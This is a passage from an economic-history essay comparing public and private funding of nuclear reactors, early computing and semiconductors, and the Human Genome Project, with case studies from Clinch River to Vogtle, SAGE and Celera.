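Congress did this even though the Senate majority leader, Howard Baker of Tennessee, strongly supported the project. The decision was easier because 60 per cent of the spending was still to come and Congress had told the department not to start any permanent buildings. The government's forecasts of nuclear growth had also been falling for years, so finishing the reactor by mistake no longer looked cheaper than cancelling it by mistake. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had approved the project's terms, no longer existed to defend it.

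France and Japan finished their breeders and took much longer to give them up.

| | Clinch River | Superphénix (France) | Monju (Japan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $1.66 billion by September 1983 | About 64 billion francs (€9.7 billion) | At least ¥1.13 trillion ($10.3 billion) |
| Operation | None | 8.6 billion kilowatt-hours, or about 300 days at full power | 250 days |
| End | Congress refused more money in 1983 | The government decided to close it in the late 1990s | The government decided to close it in 2016 |

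The figures for Superphénix come from Global Chance's *Nuclear Power*, a critical French account, but the operator's estimate of the cost was close to the national auditors' estimate. Each kilowatt-hour cost more than a euro. The government did not stop the reactor on financial grounds alone. According to a ministerial reply published by the Assemblée nationale, France's highest administrative court had already annulled the decree that allowed the reactor to run, and the previous government had not signed a new one.

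Monju's sodium coolant leaked and caught fire in 1995, and the reactor sat idle for most of the next two decades. The Japan Times (2018) reported that Japan's auditors found it had achieved 16 per cent of the intended results and would cost at least another ¥375 billion to dismantle. The spending works out at roughly $41 million for each day of operation. Even after deciding to close it, ministers said their policy of developing a fast reactor "has not changed at all", according to Takubo (2017). Monju was supposed to justify Japan's whole plan for recycling nuclear fuel, which probably made it harder to close than an ordinary power station.

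The refinancing model fits Monju well but Clinch River badly, though both reactors depended on state money. Congress could cancel Clinch River before most of the money had been spent, and few of its members represented Tennessee, where the reactor was to be built.

### Bondholders and the Washington reactors

American utilities abandoned many more reactors than governments did. Electricity Forum's *DOE approves help for Georgia reactors* says they gave up on about 100 during construction, though that number probably includes some they had barely started. Higher interest rates and tougher safety rules had raised costs, while demand for electricity grew more slowly than the utilities had forecast.

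The most spectacular failure was at a public body, the Washington Public Power Supply System, which belonged to local public utilities in Washington State. In the 1970s it set out to build five reactors at once, paying for them by selling bonds. By 1981 the estimated cost had risen from about $4 billion to almost $24 billion, and the agency could no longer borrow enough to continue with the last two plants. It cancelled them in January 1982.

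Local utilities had promised to pay for those two plants even if they never produced electricity. In June 1983 the Washington supreme court ruled that utilities in the state had lacked the authority to make that promise. The next month the agency defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds, then the largest municipal bond default in American history. It finished only one of the five reactors, one that had the backing of a federal power agency.

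The bondholders therefore imposed a hard budget constraint on a publicly owned project, but they did so late. They had lent for years because they trusted the utilities' promise, and they gave little thought to whether the region needed the electricity. A legislature could have appropriated the money to continue, but this agency had to persuade new lenders every few months.

### What buyers found in Britain

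In the late 1980s Margaret Thatcher's government prepared to sell the state electricity industry in England and Wales, including its nuclear stations. It planned to put the reactors into National Power, a company it had made large enough to support them. For the sale, managers and advisers had to estimate costs that the state board had never had to justify to investors, such as dismantling old reactors and dealing with their spent fuel. The estimates were much higher than ministers had expected. The government withdrew the oldest reactors from the sale in July 1989 and the rest in November.

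Besides the hidden liabilities, there was the problem that private investors wanted a higher return than the state did, which matters for reactors because they cost so much to build. If a reactor costs £2 billion, an owner content with 5 per cent a year over 30 years needs it to earn about £130 million a year above its running costs. Investors who want 10 per cent over 20 years need about £235 million. The reactor is equally safe and efficient in both cases, so the higher figure doesn't prove that the state had been concealing anything. But the bills for waste and dismantling had to be paid whoever owned the plants.

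The government kept the reactors when it privatised the rest of the state board, and subsidised them through a levy on electricity bills. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson, 2019) cites an estimate that restructuring and privatising the board cut costs by about 5 per cent. The government tried again in 1996, selling the newer reactors as British Energy for about £2 billion and keeping the oldest ones.

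Electricity prices then fell, and in September 2002 British Energy asked the government for help. The government lent it up to £650 million and later took on much of the cost of its old spent fuel. The original shareholders lost nearly everything, keeping only 2.5 per cent of the company when the rescue was completed in 2005. The state kept the reactors running, much as it had kept the trains running after Railtrack failed. It had little choice, because a closed reactor earns nothing but still needs staff, cooling and eventually dismantling.

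### Summer and Vogtle

The closest comparison is between two American projects, V.C. Summer in South Carolina and Vogtle in Georgia. Both were to have two AP1000 reactors, a new Westinghouse design, built under contracts signed in 2008. In both states, regulators set electricity prices high enough for a utility to recover its approved costs and earn a return. *Rising Costs and Delays Doom New Nuclear Reactors in South Carolina* (Holt, 2017) reports that no company had started building a new reactor in a state where power plants have to compete on price.

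| | V.C. Summer | Vogtle |
|---|---|---|
| Investor-owned share | 55% (South Carolina Electric & Gas) | 45.7% (Georgia Power) |
| Other owners | Santee Cooper, a state-owned utility (45%) | A group of cooperatives (30%) and municipal utilities (24.3%) |
| Early cost estimate | $9.8 billion | About $14 billion |
| Federal loan guarantees | None | Up to $12 billion |
| Outcome | Abandoned in July 2017 after the owners had spent $9 billion | Completed in 2024, seven years late, for $36.8 billion |

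Westinghouse had promised to build all four reactors at fixed prices. It filed for bankruptcy in March 2017, which let it reject those contracts and leave the owners to pay for the overruns. Toshiba, its parent company, had guaranteed the contracts, and it agreed to pay about $2.2 billion to Summer's owners and $3.7 billion to Vogtle's.

Santee Cooper, the state-owned partner at Summer, gave up first. It calculated that the construction cost of its share had risen by 57 per cent and the interest by 143 per cent (Davis, 2017, *SCANA, Santee Cooper Halt V. C. Summer Nuclear Plant Construction*). South Carolina Electric & Gas had been considering finishing one of the two reactors, but Santee Cooper refused to continue with either, and nobody could be found to replace it.

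The investor-owned company was more willing to continue partly because it expected its customers to pay. State law allowed it to seek to recover its costs even if it abandoned the plant, and POWER, a trade magazine, reported that it would ask for $4.9 billion. In late 2016 its executives learned that delays had put up to $2.2 billion in tax credits at risk, and they hid this from regulators so that the project could continue, according to the Department of Justice's *Fourth and Final V.C. Summer Executive Sentenced for Misconduct*. The former chief executive of its parent company, SCANA, went to prison for two years. Two other executives received shorter prison terms, and a third served six months of home detention.

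Santee Cooper, the state-owned utility, did not behave as a simple version of the theory would predict, with investors leaving and the state-owned utility staying. This was because it had no outside funder to rescue it and no shareholders to share the loss with its customers. Regulated prices gave its investor-owned partner a softer budget constraint.

Vogtle nearly stopped too. In September 2018 its owners argued about the rising cost and agreed to continue only after Georgia Power offered to bear more of any further overruns. They had already borrowed $5.6 billion under the federal guarantees. The Energy Department had promised to support another $3.7 billion if construction went on, but would demand faster repayment if it stopped, according to *The Last Nuclear Power Plant Under Construction in the U.S.* (Dobush, 2018). The head of the department's loan office called continuing a "commercial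 decision" but reminded the owners how much the American nuclear industry depended on it. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *DOE Loan Guarantee Program* (2019) put taxpayers' total exposure at $12.03 billion.

The guarantees probably affected the decision, because they made it cheaper to continue and more expensive to stop. But Vogtle also differed from Summer in other ways. Its owners had many more customers to share the cost and received more from Toshiba, and Georgia's regulators had chosen in 2017 to let the work go on. Public money doesn't simply explain the result either, since investors owned a smaller share of Vogtle than of Summer.

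Georgia's electricity customers have two working reactors but have paid heavily for them. A construction surcharge cost some households a total of more than $1,000, and regulators then added about $15 a month to a typical bill, according to Inside Climate News' *Two Years After Completion, Plant Vogtle Still Looms Over the Nuclear Debate*. South Carolina's customers are still paying for reactors that have never produced electricity. Santee Cooper's share of the debt was $3.6 billion.

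Those reactors may still run, because in 2025 Santee Cooper chose Brookfield, an investment firm that owns Westinghouse, to finish them. Santee Cooper said its goals included finishing them with "private money and no ratepayer or taxpayer expense". However, Brookfield plans to apply for federal loans, according to States Newsroom's *Decision on potential $2.7B sale of SC nuclear reactors* (2026). Brookfield has until the end of March 2028 to decide whether to go ahead. If it does, it would pay $2.7 billion for the unfinished plant, and Santee Cooper would keep a stake of up to 25 per cent.

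The federal government has continued to support the AP1000 design and Vogtle's main owner. In February 2026 the Energy Department announced $26.5 billion in loans to two subsidiaries of Southern Company, Georgia Power's parent. The department's *The Energy Department is Lowering Electricity Costs in Georgia and Alabama* (2026) calls this its largest loan package ever. In October the federal nuclear regulator renewed the design's certification, according to POWER's *NRC Updates AP1000 Reactor Design Certification* (2026). The next AP1000 owners will have a tested design, but they still seem to want the government to share the financial risk.

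### The waste at West Valley

Summer's owners left debts and concrete, while the West Valley plant in New York State left about 600,000 gallons of highly radioactive liquid in underground tanks. West Valley was the only commercial plant in the United States that dissolved spent reactor fuel to recover uranium and plutonium.

The Atomic Energy Commission wanted private industry to take over such work, so it offered companies its technology and a supply of fuel to process. W.R. Grace and other companies set up Nuclear Fuel Services, which completed the plant in 1966 for about $33 million, according to the West Valley Citizen Task Force. New York State owned the land and paid about 30 per cent of the construction cost, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Brief History of Reprocessing and Cleanup in West Valley, NY*.

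The plant closed in 1972 for work to expand it and reduce workers' exposure to radiation. Regulators were meanwhile tightening the rules on earthquakes and waste, and complying would have cost about $600 million. In 1976 the company announced it was leaving the business. Its agreements let it hand the site over to New York, because the commission had decided from the start that a private company was unsuited to looking after such waste indefinitely.

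The company had paid into a fund for the site's perpetual care. The fund held about $2.9 million in 1977, when GAO's *Issues Related To The Closing Of The Nuclear Fuel Services* (1977) called it "wholly insufficient". Estimates for disposing of the waste ranged from $58 million to $567 million, excluding the cost of dismantling the plant. No one was sure how long the tanks would last, either. In 1965, before the plant opened, water had collected in the excavation and floated the tanks' concrete vaults three or four feet out of the ground. The builder concluded that the steel tanks inside were unharmed, and the commission accepted this without having the welds examined again.

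In 1980 Congress ordered the Energy Department to clean up most of the site and pay 90 per cent of the cost. By February 2020 the department had spent about $3.1 billion, according to GAO's *Nuclear Waste* (2021). That is more than ten times the cost of building the plant, even after adjusting for inflation. ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2021) reported that the remaining work could cost between $1.4 billion and $10.6 billion. The department has solidified the liquid waste, but it remains on the site because no facility is authorised to take it.

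Government shared responsibility for the costs that the company left to the public at West Valley, because it had attracted the investors, supplied most of the fuel and agreed to terms that let the investors leave. *Defense Origin of the Nuclear Materials Processed and the Wastes Generated* (Shaw, 2018) reports that more than 70 per cent of the fuel came from contracts with the Atomic Energy Commission, mostly for the military program. This was testimony by a New York official who wanted the federal government to pay more, but the congressional committee behind the 1980 law had also said that most of the contracts were military.

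New York had required the company to set money aside in advance, the kind of rule Shavell examined, but the sum was far too small. Taxpayers are paying here, as they are at Hanford, although Hanford never had a private owner who could leave.

### The limit on accident liability

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which Congress passed after Brookhaven's first accident study, does something similar for reactor accidents. It requires owners to arrange cover in advance and limits what they can be made to pay. Each site must now carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator contributes up to about $166 million for each reactor it runs. With about 95 reactors, the total comes to roughly $16 billion. It was about $660 million when Dubin and Rothwell (1987), in *Preparing for the Improbable*, examined the law's effect on safety. The industry owes nothing beyond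 the limit, and Congress has promised only to consider what else to do.

The arrangement is better for victims than relying on one company, which might go bankrupt after an accident. But Brookhaven's unpublished 1965 worst-case estimate of $17 billion is about $170 billion in today's money, around ten times the limit.

The limit also weakens the incentive to be careful. If one reactor caused $100 billion of damage, its owner would pay no more into the shared fund than the owner of a similar reactor on the other side of the country. But the shared fund also gives each operator a reason to worry about the others' safety. After Three Mile Island, the industry set up its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Wolak and Taylor give the institute much of the credit for the industry's success in managing risk, though they warn that changes in the electricity market have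 created new conflicts between safety and profit.

### Safety after a change of owner

Starting in the late 1990s, some American states stopped regulating the prices power plants could charge. Utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to companies that had to compete in wholesale markets. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. But the new owners also had more to lose when a reactor stopped, because an idle reactor earned them nothing, while a regulated utility could usually recover its costs from customers.

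Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) compared changes in safety at the reactors that utilities sold with changes at the others over the same period. Its measures of safety included unplanned shutdowns, fires, serious rule violations and workers' radiation exposure. Suppose incidents fell from ten a year to six at the sold reactors and from ten to eight at the others. The method would attribute a fall of two incidents a year to the sale, assuming both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

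She found that safety improved after the sales and that the reactors generated more electricity. Hausman's summary for general readers, *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse*, concludes more cautiously that safety did not get worse and may have improved. Either conclusion counts against the fear that competition makes owners careless, as did Evans's study of British railways.

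Hausman's study is weaker evidence about public ownership, because it compared reactors selling power at market prices with reactors selling at regulated prices, and investors owned most of the reactors in both groups. The reactors that were sold were not chosen at random, so they may have had more room to improve. Her measures also cover fairly common problems, most of which cost the owner money. A new owner could become better at preventing shutdowns without becoming better at preventing a disaster like Chernobyl, where most of the harm would fall on other people.

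The timing also favoured the new owners. Natural gas was expensive for much of the 2000s, which kept electricity prices and nuclear profits high, but it became much cheaper after 2008. Hausman (2014) noted that some ageing plants might struggle to stay profitable in the long term. If Cohn and Wardlaw's findings on injuries apply to reactors, safety is most likely to suffer at those plants.

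## Computing and semiconductors: from defence buyers to venture capital

Computing stopped relying on state support after about twenty years, whereas nuclear power still relies on it after seventy. Before 1960 the American government paid for roughly three-quarters of the computer field, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). By 1978 the government bought only a tenth of the country's integrated circuits, and private venture funds were backing many of the new companies. Unlike plutonium, computers became cheap enough for ordinary businesses to want them.

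### Whirlwind and SAGE

Whirlwind began in 1944 as part of a Navy project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to build a flight simulator that could imitate any aircraft. Jay Forrester, the engineer in charge of its computer, had decided by early 1946 to build a general-purpose digital machine that could respond to events as they happened. He had planned a two-year program costing $875,000. By 1947 he expected the computer alone to cost almost $3 million, and by 1949 it was taking nearly 65 per cent of the Office of Naval Research's budget for mathematics. Redmond (1975) records in *Project Whirlwind* that some critics thought the team was spending public money extravagantly on research too risky for peacetime.

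The Navy then planned to cut Whirlwind's annual budget from $1.15 million to $250,000, the kind of cut that a state will struggle to make according to the refinancing model. But George Valley, an MIT physicist who advised the Air Force on Soviet bombers, realised that the machine could process radar reports. The Air Force took over and eventually spent $13.8 million on Whirlwind, compared with the Navy's $3.6 million.

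Whirlwind survived because the American state had several budgets, so the project's engineers could find a second funder, much as a founder finds a new investor. Having several budgets also helps to explain why the government paid for so many computers at once. At least 19 government-funded projects produced a computer between 1945 and 1955, according to Mowery (2011) in *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software*. Qian and Xu expect a state to fund few parallel attempts, but they are describing a state with one central funder rather than rival armed services.

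The Air Force wanted Whirlwind for SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, a network of computers that combined radar reports so that operators could track enemy aircraft. In 1953 IBM, Burroughs, Western Electric and the RAND Corporation became its prime contractors, according to History of Computer Communications. SAGE cost an estimated $8 billion to $12 billion, roughly four or five times as much as the Manhattan Project before adjusting for inflation. The Air Force opened the first centre in 1958 and the last of 23 in 1963. By then the main threat came from missiles, which SAGE could not track, although the Soviet Union still had bombers. The Air Force finished the network anyway and kept parts of it running until the 1980s.

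IBM built 56 computers for SAGE and earned more than $500 million. Over half of its data-processing revenue in the 1950s came from Air Force contracts, according to Noble in *IBM Research Center*. IBM also learned to mass-produce magnetic-core memory, which stored each bit in a tiny magnetised ring and became the industry's standard. It drew on SAGE for the airline reservation system it sold in 1964. A company that split off from RAND to write SAGE's software had trained more than 10,000 people by 1963, and 6,000 of them had moved to other businesses. Mowery attributes IBM's success to the sales and manufacturing skills it had built over decades of making office machines, as well as to public money.

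### Chips for missiles and the Moon

Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, invented the transistor in 1947 without government funding. According to Slomovic's *Anteing Up* (1988), the lab's managers worried that the military would classify the device, so they told the armed services about it only a week before announcing it to the public. The military did not classify it, and later paid to distribute 3,000 copies of the proceedings of a Bell Labs symposium on transistors.

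An integrated circuit, or chip, combines transistors and other components on one piece of semiconductor. In the late 1950s the Army, Navy and Air Force each paid for a different way to shrink electronics. The Army spent $26 million on one of them, mostly at the electronics company RCA. All of these approaches failed, as Langlois and Steinmueller (1999) point out in *The Evolution of Competitive Advantage in the Worldwide Semiconductor Industry, 1947-1996*. Texas Instruments in 1958 and Fairchild Semiconductor in 1959 developed the successful designs without government support. But both companies knew the military badly wanted smaller electronics, and Mowery compares the prospect of large orders to a prize.

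Private customers were sceptical of integrated circuits at first, and IBM decided against them for its new System/360 computers. In 1962 NASA chose them for the computer that would guide Apollo spacecraft to the Moon, and soon afterwards the US Air Force chose them for the Minuteman II nuclear missile. The figures below come from the economist John Tilton's 1971 study of the industry.

| | Total chip sales | Government share | Average price |
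|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | 100% | $50.00 |
| 1963 | $16 million | 94% | $31.60 |
| 1964 | $41 million | 85% | $18.50 |
| 1965 | $79 million | 72% | $8.33 |
| 1966 | $148 million | 53% | $5.05 |
| 1967 | $228 million | 43% | $3.32 |
| 1968 | $312 million | 37% | $2.33 |

The shares for 1962 to 1964 are estimates. The government's share fell while its spending rose, because other customers' spending rose faster.

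The military would pay $50 for a chip because a failure in flight was expensive. Suppose a missile's computer has 10,000 soldered connections, each with a 99.99 per cent chance of surviving the flight. The chance that all survive is 37 per cent. If chips reduce the number of connections to 1,000, that chance rises to 90 per cent. On a $1 million missile, the improvement is worth about $530,000, while 2,000 chips at $50 each cost $100,000. The owner of an office computer can call a repairman, so the computer's maker might pay no more than $5 a chip.

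Manufacturers could not get the price down to $5 without first making many chips that sold for more. Tilton found that costs fell by 20 to 30 per cent each time a company doubled its cumulative output. Dividing sales by price in the table gives about 80,000 chips in 1962 and 134 million in 1968. Consistent with Tilton's finding, the price fell by about 23 per cent with each doubling of cumulative output. The government bought the expensive early chips, and by about 1966 the price was low enough for other buyers.

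The government judged chips better than it judged research proposals. In 1959 newer companies received 22 per cent of its semiconductor research money but made 69 per cent of the sales to the military. A buyer can test a finished part, whereas a committee choosing between research proposals has to guess which will work, as Qian and Xu emphasise. The military also required that a second company be able to make each chip, which protected the military if a supplier failed and spread technical knowledge through the industry.

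### Where the private money came from

American Research and Development, the first venture capital company that did not depend on a rich family, began in Boston in 1946. Its founders included Karl Compton, the president of MIT. Hsu and Kenney (2005), in *Organizing venture capital*, trace the idea to the collapse of New England's textile industry. Employment in Massachusetts cotton mills had fallen from 124,000 in 1919 to fewer than 30,000 by 1940, and the founders believed that new technology companies could replace the lost jobs if someone funded them.

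In 1957 the company paid $70,000 for 70 per cent of Digital Equipment Corporation, a new computer maker, according to the Computer History Museum's *General Doriot (l.) and Ken Olsen*. STVP's *Venture Capital's Historic Home Run* (2024) puts the gain at 70,000 per cent by the time Digital went public, which would make the stake worth about $49 million. Digital's founder, Ken Olsen, had worked on Whirlwind and said his company was based entirely on its technology. Taxpayers had funded that technology and owned no shares in Digital, although MIT earned $25 million in royalties from core memory.

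Fairchild Semiconductor's money came from an established business, Fairchild Camera and Instrument, although History of Computer Communications' *The Integrated Circuit* says that venture capital funded it. Eight engineers had left the laboratory of William Shockley, one of the transistor's inventors, and a young banker, Arthur Rock, found them this sponsor. Fairchild Camera and Instrument had an option to buy them out, which it used in 1959, so it received most of the later profit. Rock later became a leading venture capitalist.

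The government also helped create the venture capital industry. The Small Business Investment Act of 1958 let licensed investment companies add cheap government loans to their own capital. About 700 of these companies existed by the mid-1960s, but many did badly. They owed regular interest on the loans, while young technology companies often pay their investors nothing for years.

Limited partnerships suited the business better and had displaced American Research and Development's model by the 1970s. Investors in a partnership commit money for about ten years, and the managers take a share of the profit. These funds grew greatly after the Labor Department said in 1979 that pension managers could make some risky investments as long as the whole portfolio was prudent. The economists Paul Gompers and Josh Lerner report that new commitments to venture funds rose from $424 million in 1978 to more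 than $4 billion in 1986, while the pension funds' share rose from 15 per cent to over half. The pension rule was not the only cause, because Congress had also cut the tax on capital gains in 1978. The industry that grew from these changes later backed many AI companies.

### Paying in stages

Venture capitalists normally release money in rounds so that they can stop funding a company that disappoints. Suppose a start-up needs $2 million to find out whether its idea works and another $8 million to build the product. The idea has a 20 per cent chance of working, in which case the finished company would be worth $40 million. An investor who commits all $10 million at the start can expect to get back $8 million, a loss of $2 million. If the investor pays $2 million first and the rest only if the idea works, the expected profit is $4.4 million.

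According to *Flexibility Versus Agency* (Roth, 2018), the case for paying more at once is that a company with all its money in hand can work more efficiently. If this cut the total cost in the example to $7 million, paying upfront would earn $1 million, still less than paying in stages. But if the chance of success were 90 per cent, paying upfront at that cost would earn $29 million, against $26.8 million in stages. Staging is therefore most useful when nobody knows whether an idea will work.

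Gompers (1995), in *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital*, tested whether investors behave this way, using a random sample of 794 companies. Investors checked on companies more often in industries with more research and fewer tangible assets. This makes sense because investors can sell a failed company's factory but recover little from a failed experiment. Companies that eventually went public also received more rounds and more money than those that didn't. This is consistent with investors cutting off weaker companies, though a company that survives longer also has time for more rounds.

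Researchers on state projects sometimes had far more freedom than a founder with a year's money in the bank. Norman Taylor, one of SAGE's designers, recalled building a very large memory with money from a fund for advanced research, without asking the steering committee. "We didn't tell anybody what it was for; we didn't have to," he said.

### Strategic Computing and the Fifth Generation

By the 1980s the American military was too small a customer to direct the chip industry. In 1980 the military started a program for very fast military chips, planning to spend slightly more than $200 million over six years. The program took ten years, cost nearly $900 million and missed its objectives, according to Mowery.

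Japan and the United States also started large state programs in artificial intelligence. Japan's trade ministry launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982. The Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, began Strategic Computing the next year and used the Japanese project to help persuade Congress to fund its own. Each government feared falling behind, though neither could be sure that the other's plans would work.

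| | Fifth Generation | Strategic Computing |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Computers that reason by logic, running many operations in parallel | Machine intelligence for a driverless vehicle, a pilot's assistant and naval battle management |
| Public spending | More than ¥50 billion (about $400 million) | About $1 billion |
| Ending | The main project finished in 1992, and the ministry gave its software away | DARPA cut back the AI work in the late 1980s and moved towards faster computers, and the program faded out by 1993 |

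Japan's researchers built working parallel machines, but few customers wanted them, because ordinary computers had improved so quickly. The ministry had chosen a single approach, logic programming, at the start and mostly kept to it for ten years. Qian and Xu expect a weakness close to this from a state in a field where nobody yet knows what will work.

DARPA spread its money more widely and changed course sooner. In 1987 the new head of its computing office, Jacob Schwartz, sharply cut AI funding because he doubted that existing methods would achieve much. DARPA also gave up on the driverless vehicle, which could follow a road but was far from ready for a battlefield. Its managers could move money to other computing projects, which made stopping easier, as in the model where a funder has a better use for the next million. Schwartz may have stopped some good work, since later AI researchers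 returned to several of the program's goals.

### False missile alerts and the Therac-25

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks, showed a massive Soviet missile launch. Data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles, and decided within minutes that the alarm was false, but some fighter aircraft had already taken off.

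On 3 June 1980 other command centres saw reports of incoming missiles in numbers that kept changing, and bomber crews started their engines. NORAD left the equipment running unchanged to try to catch the fault, which recurred three days later. Engineers traced it to a faulty chip that reportedly cost 46 cents. The system constantly sent test messages reporting zero missiles, and the chip had changed some of the zeros to twos. The system had no check for such errors. The Air Force added one, changed the test messages and built a separate facility for testing software. Reporters learned of the first alert within days, and Congress investigated.

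The Therac-25, a radiation machine for treating cancer, harmed people for much longer before anyone found the cause. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, a company owned by the Canadian government, sold it to hospitals. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner's 1993 investigation describes six massive overdoses in the United States and Canada between June 1985 and January 1987, at least three of them fatal. Some patients received perhaps a hundred times the intended dose.

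An earlier model had hardware that blocked the beam if the machine was set up wrongly. On the Therac-25, the company relied on software to do this. If an operator selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry within about eight seconds, the machine could fire its strongest beam without the metal target in place. The earlier model had the same software error, but its hardware kept the error from hurting anyone.

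The company told hospitals that an overdose was impossible, and told some of them that it knew of no similar accidents. After two patients received overdoses in Tyler, Texas, in 1986, a hospital physicist and the machine's operator worked out how to reproduce the fault. American regulators declared the machine defective that May. Hospitals stopped routine treatment only after a different software error caused the sixth overdose in January 1987, and they did not resume it until the company had added independent hardware protection.

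Both organisations belonged to governments, so private ownership cannot explain why one found its errors so much faster. NORAD's officers could check the computer's warning against separate sensors, while a hospital had no second instrument to show what dose a patient had just received. The Canadian company also had customers to reassure, which seems to have given it much the same reason to play down accidents as a private manufacturer would have had.

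### Who took the early risk

The economist Mariana Mazzucato argues in *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013) that governments took the early risks in computing and other technologies, while investors arrived later and kept most of the profit. Critics such as Alberto Mingardi and Deirdre McCloskey reply that armies bought what they needed for war without planning to create an industry, and that her list of successes doesn't show what would have happened without the state. Slomovic had raised a similar doubt about chips in 1988. Telephone companies and computer makers would probably have needed chips eventually, so the government may have brought the industry forward by only a few years.

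Mazzucato's argument fits SAGE well, since no private customer would have paid billions of dollars for real-time computing in the 1950s. It fits the invention of the chip badly, because Texas Instruments and Fairchild risked their own money while the military's preferred designs failed. The government's early chip purchases partly support it. They totalled only about $54 million from 1962 to 1964, but they came when IBM would not buy. European companies had no comparable military or computer market, which Langlois and Steinmueller think explains much of the gap that opened between them and American companies. Air Force orders helped the industry, though critics are right that the Air Force was buying missiles rather than planning an industry.

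Mazzucato also proposes that the state should sometimes take shares in the companies it supports, and in August 2025 the American government did so with the chipmaker Intel. It agreed to pay $8.9 billion for 9.9 per cent of the company, at $20.47 a share, using grants it had already awarded Intel but not yet paid. Taxpayers will gain if the shares rise, but the government now has a financial reason to rescue Intel as well as a strategic one.

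The government has less control than a venture capitalist would normally demand. It has no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It can buy another 5 per cent at $20 a share if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip-manufacturing business, which discourages Intel from leaving that business. The original grants paid Intel only as it reached construction and production milestones. The new deal dropped most of those conditions and gave Intel about $5.7 billion sooner than planned.

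## Biotechnology: the genome race and safety rules tied to public grants

From 1998 to 2001 a public project and a private company both tried to read the human genome, the roughly three billion chemical letters of DNA that make up a person's genetic instructions. The government and private investors were paying for the same work at the same time, whereas in computing they had mostly paid for different stages. Reading DNA endangers nobody, so the race is evidence only about speed and openness. Biotechnology can hurt people when researchers treat patients or alter germs, and American safety rules for work on germs depend partly on who funds it.

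### A public project gets a rival

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 under the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, and the Department of Energy. The agencies expected it to take 15 years, according to the National Human Genome Research Institute's *Human Genome Project Timeline*, and miniPCR's *The Human Genome Project* puts its budget at $3 billion. In May 1998, when most of the genome was still unread, the biologist Craig Venter formed a company, Celera, to sequence all of it in three years. Most of Celera's money came from Perkin-Elmer, which made DNA sequencing machines and also sold them to the public laboratories.

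The machines could read only several hundred letters at a time, so both sides had to break DNA into fragments and match up the overlaps. The public project first copied long stretches of DNA inside bacteria and worked out where each stretch belonged, then broke up and read one stretch at a time. Celera skipped the mapping, broke up the entire genome at once and used computers to match the fragments. This was like doing one enormous jigsaw puzzle instead of thousands of small ones. It was quicker to start, but DNA contains many repeated passages, so a fragment could seem to fit in several places. The public project had considered and rejected this method for the human genome. Qian and Xu would expect a central funder to back one approach and an outsider to try the other.

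In October 1998, five months after Celera's launch, the public project moved its completion date up by two years. *New goals for the U.S. Human Genome Project* (1998) set targets of a rough draft by the end of 2001 and the full sequence by the end of 2003. The plan described itself as "ambitious" and even "audacious", according to *The Human Genome Project Aims for 2003* (1998). Both were finished early, the draft in June 2000 and the full sequence in April 2003.

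The project had already been speeding up, though many observers credited Celera with the change. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Research Goals* explains that planners had revised the first five-year plan in 1993 because of unexpected progress, and sequencing machines kept improving. Celera's influence is clearest in the decision to publish a draft. The public scientists had been aiming for a near-perfect sequence, but they settled for a rough one first to make most of the genome public as soon as possible.

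On 26 June 2000 President Clinton announced the draft human genome at the White House with Venter and Francis Collins, who led the public project, beside him. The UC Santa Cruz Genomics Institute's *NHGRI commemorates 20th anniversary of White House event announcing draft human genome* describes the ceremony, which Tony Blair joined by video. The two sides published their drafts separately in February 2001.

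Celera's speed depended partly on public spending. Since 1996 the public laboratories had posted new data online within 24 hours, and Celera could use it like anyone else. Celera's own machines read each letter of the genome about five times on average, and the company added public data equivalent to about three more readings. Leaders of the public project later argued that Celera's method would not have worked without this data, which Celera's scientists disputed.

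Celera stopped sequencing once it had published its draft. Drug companies were paying it between $5 million and $15 million a year for access, but they were buying only a head start, because the public project was due to release the same genes by 2003. "They didn't want to wait for it," Venter said. Filling the remaining gaps would have cost Celera money and given it little more to sell. The company moved into drugs and medical tests, and the public project finished the genome.

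### What Celera's restrictions cost

Between 2001 and 2003 Celera used contracts, rather than patents or trade secrecy, to control the genes that only it had sequenced. Academics could view the data for free, but nobody could redistribute it, and commercial users had to negotiate a licence. The economist Heidi Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, measured the effect on later research. Of 27,882 known genes, Celera had controlled 1,682 for a year or two.

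| | Genes Celera controlled | Other genes sequenced in 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Average scientific papers, 2001 to 2009 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Used in a diagnostic test by 2009 | 3.0% | 5.4% |

This comparison exaggerates the effect, because the public project had sequenced some medically important genes first and left Celera with less interesting ones. Williams therefore also followed individual genes over time and found that research on a gene increased once it became public. She then compared the 1,047 Celera genes that the public project released in 2002 with the 635 it released in 2003. Scientists had shown about equal interest in the two groups beforehand, but knowledge about the second group lagged for years. Scientists seem to have lost about a year of research because of Celera's extra year of control, and they never made it up. Overall, she estimates that the restrictions reduced later research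 and product development by 20 to 30 per cent.

That loss is measured against a world in which Celera's genes were free from 2001. Without Celera, many of those genes would not have been available until 2002 or 2003, so the study does not show that the company slowed research overall. Williams suggests a lump-sum reward as an alternative. For example, the government could have paid Celera to release its data at once. This would have kept the benefit of a private rival without the restrictions, but officials would have had to agree on a price with a company that knew its data would soon be worthless.

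### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old from Arizona, had a partial deficiency of a liver enzyme that helps the body get rid of ammonia. He controlled it with diet and drugs. In September 1999 he joined a safety trial at the University of Pennsylvania, where doctors gave him a modified cold virus carrying a working copy of the gene he needed. His immune system reacted violently, and he died four days later, on 17 September. According to *Estate of Gelsinger v. Trustees of University of Pennsylvania*, by the legal scholar Robin Fretwell Wilson (2009), he was the first person reported to have died in a gene-therapy trial.

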